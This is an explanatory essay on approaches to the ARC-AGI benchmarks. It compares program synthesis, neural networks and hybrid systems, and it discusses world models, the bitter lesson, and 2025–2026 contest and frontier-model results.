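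Li and colleagues compare their approach to dual-process theories in psychology, which divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation. They suggest that this division may reflect the kinds of problems that exist, and not just a quirk of the human mind. They note that people switch back and forth between the two, whereas their system tries one and then the other.

### Combining them since 2024

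The contest moved in 2025 to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles that usually combine two or more rules and resist brute-force search. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% within the contest's computing limits. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers' report, attributes the top three entries' progress to test-time training and to combining models. But NVARC didn't combine induction with transduction. ARC Prize describes its entry as a test-time-trained model in the style of the ARChitects, together with small networks that repeatedly refine an answer, all trained on a lot of synthetic data.

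Li and colleagues wrote that training transductive networks on more data was unlikely to be fruitful, but NVARC won with much the same approach. They were equally pessimistic about smarter program search, although elsewhere in the paper they conclude from program search's poor results on a small budget that smarter search should help a lot.

Case and Danger's AlexNot, a 2026 system with no neural network, supports the more hopeful view of search. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes how it uses evolutionary search to look for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples, with hand-written pattern detectors guiding the search toward promising candidates. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. The third-placed team in 2025 scored 12.64% on the private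 puzzles.

AlexNot needs less than five minutes for all 240 hidden puzzles in the contest, which leaves almost all of the allotted time for a neural system. Case and Danger paired it with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. So program search can take little enough compute to help on contest hardware, where Li and colleagues' version had gained one puzzle. The improvement over NVARC alone is probably less than the 7.5-point difference in scores, because the scores come from different puzzles. According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), the live leaderboard uses one hidden set of 120 puzzles and the final ranking uses another.

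AlexNot also complicates the idea that intuition is neural and deliberation is symbolic. Its pattern detectors are ordinary code, but they do the job of intuition by suggesting what to try first. Case and Danger see their result as an argument for hybrids and don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

Like Li and colleagues' system, this pairing runs two separate solvers on the same puzzle. Li and colleagues wanted closer integration, such as a programming language whose basic operations are neural networks, so that a program could use a network that recognizes "roughly horizontal" as easily as it adds two numbers. Tavares considered a similar idea on the March panel, according to the show's description, with neural operators inside the interpreter that runs a program. Joffe and Eliasmith (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, take a step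 in this direction with a solver that is inspired by dual-process theory and writes programs about the objects in a grid.

A simpler way to connect the two is to let a language model write code, run it and respond to the result. In 2026 ARC Prize gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of the benchmark, to a small open-source language model that plays the games this way.

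## Can deep learning alone generalize as people do?

The March 2025 panel discussed why neural networks might need help from programs at all. Its three members located the problem in different places.

According to the show's description, Chollet's view comes from his work at Google with Christian Szegedy on neural networks that prove theorems. That work convinced him that gradient descent can't learn discrete algorithms, even when the network could represent the right one. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, changes the weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the error, so it depends on half-right solutions having less error than wrong ones.

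A standard example is deciding whether a string of 20 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A small network can compute the answer exactly. But a network that uses only 19 of the 20 digits is right half the time, no better than guessing, so its error doesn't show that it is close to the solution. A search over programs avoids this problem because "add up the digits and check whether the total is odd" is only two steps long.

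Ellis asked how much of the bottleneck is the learning mechanism and how much is the representation. The same example shows that the representation matters even when the learning mechanism stays the same. If the network learns to write down a running answer after each digit, each step only has to combine the previous answer with one new digit, which gradient descent learns easily.

Tavares considered changing the programming language itself by putting neural operators inside its interpreter. That would make programs somewhat less reliable. If each neural operation is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step program runs correctly about 60% of the time.

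Two later experiments suggest that representation matters a lot. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by mvakde, describes a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learned from ARC-style puzzles alone in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the first ARC's public evaluation puzzles. Much of that score depended on two features of the representation, a three-dimensional code for each cell's position and a separate learned code for each puzzle. Without either one, the score fell to 24%. Hu (2026), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, reached 60.4% by treating the grids as images. That network had also seen only ARC data, and it adapted to each new puzzle by test-time training.

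These results count against the strongest reading of Chollet's claim, since ARC's rules are discrete and every cell of an answer must be correct. But each puzzle tests its rule on only one or two grids, so a network can fill those in correctly without having learned an algorithm that would work on any grid.

### Learning by trying things out

In Machine Learning Street Talk's April interview, *How Machines Learn to Ignore the Noise* (2025), Ellis and Tavares made a case for active learning that was partly about data. The interview's references include Bayesian models of human learning, which offer one account of how people can learn from a few observations.

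In an invented example, a screen shows a button and a lamp. The first two presses each light the lamp for a moment, but the third does nothing. Perhaps the battery is empty, perhaps every third press fails, or perhaps the button works at random, two times out of three. The first two explanations predict exactly what happened, while the third gives it a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 15%. If all three were equally plausible at the start, then by Bayes' rule the first two now have a probability of about 47% each, and the third has about 7%.

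Pressing the button once more would help the learner tell the first two explanations apart, while watching the screen for another hour would not. If the lamp lights, the battery isn't empty, and the probability of "every third press fails" rises to 91%. Four presses are then nearly enough to settle the question, because the learner chose the fourth to distinguish between the explanations.

The lamp also has a hidden state. The screen looks the same before every press, yet the results differ, so no rule about visible things can explain them. The program needs a variable that the learner never sees:

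```
hidden count = 0

when someone presses the button:
    if count is 2, do nothing and set count back to 0
    otherwise, light the lamp for a moment and add 1 to count
```

Tavares's system Autumn works on problems of this kind. According to the show's description, it uses observations of an interactive environment to synthesize the environment's source code, including state that it can't observe directly. Tavares called this a form of computational science. Such a synthesizer has to account for every change on the screen. Rules about visible objects are enough unless the same scene and the same action lead to different outcomes. The synthesizer then has to add a hidden variable and rules for when it changes. The finished program is a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to actions. An agent can plan by running the program, without acting in the environment itself.

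A complicated game needs a long program, and long programs are hard to find. Ellis's group dealt with this in PoE-World, which Ndea covered in a January 2026 podcast with its lead author, Ellis's doctoral student Wasu "Top" Piriyakulkij. It replaces the single program with many small ones, called experts, each of which encodes one causal rule. Each expert *i* gives a probability *pᵢ* to every possible next state *s*, and the system multiplies them:

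P(*s*) ∝ *p*₁(*s*)^*w*₁ × *p*₂(*s*)^*w*₂ × …

The weights *w* express how far to trust each expert, and the system learns them from a small number of demonstrations.

For instance, one expert might predict that pressing "right" moves a character right with 90% probability. Another might predict that a character beside a wall stays put with 90% probability. With equal weights, a character at the wall has an even chance of moving. If the wall expert has twice the weight, the products are 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 for moving and 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 for staying, so the character stays put with 90% probability. Away from walls, the second expert gives both outcomes equal probability, so the prediction depends only on the first. This makes it possible to add a rule without rewriting the old ones.

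Piriyakulkij and colleagues tried this on Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, a well-known test of exploration. Ndea reports that the resulting simulators were accurate and generalized to new environments after very little data.

In the Kempner seminar, Ellis presented agents that program world models in this way, with applications in robotics. He also compared symbolic programs with purely neural representations, including in-context learning, and found that neither strictly dominates the other and that they play complementary roles in inductive reasoning. His position is more modest than Chollet's and allows that neural networks may do better on many problems.

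Project MARA, which Ellis and Tavares described in both conversations, tests whether agents can learn actively. In an ordinary ARC puzzle, the designer has already chosen informative examples, such as the second pair in the mirror puzzle. In MARA's tasks, the agent has to find such examples itself by deciding what to try, then build a world model from the results. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a similar test that puts an agent into a game with no instructions or stated goal.

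### The bitter lesson

About 49 minutes into the interview, the conversation turned to the best-known argument against building so much structure into a learner, Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an agent through rewards), argues that general methods that scale with computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge. In chess and Go, programs that encoded human strategy lost to programs that relied on massive search and learning. Speech recognition and computer vision followed the same course. Researchers kept building in their own ideas about how thinking works, which helped at first but later held back progress.

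Much of Ellis's work is open to this objection. People chose DreamCoder's starting primitives and wrote the 100 solutions from which Li and colleagues generated their puzzles. Even the idea that knowledge should take the form of programs is a theory about minds, and a network with enough data and computing power might find something better.

Sutton's essay doesn't count against program search itself, however, because he names search, along with learning, as a method that scales. Ellis also doesn't want people to write the knowledge in by hand. The panel discussed the failure of Cyc, a project that tried to do that for decades. The objection applies most to the choice of language and primitives in Ellis's approach, and he has tried to make the machine learn those too.

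Sutton also shares one of Ellis and Tavares's doubts about large language models. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he objects that these models imitate what people say, have no goal in the outside world, and get no feedback from it on whether an action was right. Sutton uses "world model" to mean a model that predicts the results of an agent's own actions, so that the agent can learn when the results surprise it.

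### What large models have done since

When Ellis gave the interview, ARC-AGI-2 was new, and that year's winning contest entry scored only 24%. ARC-AGI-3 looked even harder. Every leading model scored below 1% when it launched, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, but one of those models scored 100% within eight months.

The ARC-AGI-2 scores below and the ARC-AGI-3 scores with an adapter come from ARC Prize's *Results*, current to 20 November 2026. The standard scores come from the news site Paktechstan's account of ARC Prize's 2026 results.

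| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, with adapter | ARC-AGI-3, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |

The last two columns differ in what is retained between moves. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes, while the adapter also keeps its reasoning. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, who remember their reasoning between moves.

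Scores in the contest, whose entries must run offline on a small budget, improved almost as much. Paktechstan reports that four teams passed the 85% target on ARC-AGI-2, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* states that this year's grand prize goes to the top score, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Chen as the winner. On ARC-AGI-3, the best contest entry, from the Zurich lab Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and that track's $700,000 grand prize is still unclaimed.

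Systems built on large neural networks did not stall on ARC, though a listener could have taken the panel to mean they would. Their scores don't show whether the networks alone were responsible.

### Does a model that writes code count?

Many of the best results came from language models that write programs. The company Poetiq built a system in which a model writes code for each ARC puzzle. The system runs the code, checks it, fixes the errors and combines several independent attempts, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. This is induction in Ellis's sense, with a language model proposing the programs.

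Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, did the same for interactive games. Their system, Schema, has a model decide which objects and variables matter, write the game's mechanics as an executable program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use the program to plan. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing the model's weights.

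Some of that gain comes from the scoring, because Zeng and colleagues used more reasoning to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Some may come from better memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI raised the same model's score from its official 7.8% to above Opus 5's score of about 30% just by keeping its reasoning between steps and summarizing old context. Memory alone could therefore account for a sizable part of Schema's improvement, though probably not most of it.

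In Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), a member of the team at Tufa Labs, which sponsored both of Ellis's episodes, said they had first trained a model to predict actions directly from a game's frames, and that it generalized badly. One reason he gave is that such a model uses the same effort on every move, while a person thinks hard about the route through a maze and then walks it. The team's later agent writes Python programs that serve as a simplified world model, and searches them with standard algorithms.

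Scarfe, the host, asked whether such an agent is inductive if its reasoning applies only to the game it is playing. The team member thought it was, because you can read the reasoning and see whether the agent understands the game. By Ellis's stricter definition, the agent's Python world models count as induction, but its reasoning in English doesn't.

None of these systems uses deep learning alone in the sense the panel discussed. A neural network proposes the program, but an ordinary interpreter runs it exactly, and the check against past observations doesn't rely on the network.

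According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. It wrote the mechanics down as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. Ellis and Tavares had argued for this kind of representation, but here a trained network produced it without a purpose-built synthesizer. Chollet could be right that gradient descent doesn't put a game's algorithm into the weights, but it may be enough for gradient descent to produce a network that can write the algorithm down.

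A model may rely on more than the rules it writes down, though. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter and 62.7% with notes alone. If its notes had contained everything it had worked out about a game, losing the rest of its reasoning should have done little harm. So either the notes left out rules it had found, or it relied on something it didn't write as rules.

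### As efficient as people?

ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A high score on the static puzzles is weak evidence of that efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 measures part of it by comparing the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people take when they first see the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as this human baseline. According to the Tufa Labs team, an agent that needs two or three times as many actions as a person scores close to zero.

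Tufa Labs won the preview contest with a system that built no model of the game's rules. It tried thousands of actions and learned which ones changed the picture on the screen. ARC Prize responded by making the games harder and counting actions, which stopped that approach from working.

By this measure, the best models have caught up with people. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also cost less to run when it reasoned more, because it needed fewer moves. In the standard setup, it cost about $26,000 at the highest reasoning setting and $48,000 at a medium one.

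Weaker agents still explore in ways that people don't. The Tufa Labs team described a maze in which their agent worked out that it had to reach the exit, but stopped one move short. The last square appeared to lie outside the maze, so the agent concluded that it couldn't go there, whereas a person would have tried it.

Evidence from outside ARC supports the same conclusion as GPT-6 Astra's result. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports on a test in which models play the board game *Earthborne Rangers* ten times. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially with practice, and they improved almost as much as people do.

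These measures start counting when the model first sees the game, so they leave out the data it was trained on beforehand. mvakde argues that large models are not data-efficient at all. Models that had done well on the first ARC did badly when ARC-AGI-2 appeared, which shouldn't have happened if they had learned general reasoning. Scores then rose again, while models without the later stages of training stayed in single digits. mvakde infers that AI companies train their models on large numbers of artificial puzzles of the same type. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, and it explains the board game result less well than the ARC scores.

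Published costs also leave out training. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the contest's computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model, which anyone can download, scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for four cents a puzzle, excluding training. That is more than twice the winning score of 2025 for about a tenth of the budget per puzzle.

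mvakde's own transformer gives an idea of what a network can do without all that training. With only about a thousand puzzles to learn from, it solved 44% of the first ARC but just 7% of ARC-AGI-2. The comparison is rough, since the network is also far smaller than a language model. Nor do people start from nothing. As the conversation with Tufa Labs acknowledged, they have millions of years of evolution behind them, and it is hard to say how much training data that is worth.
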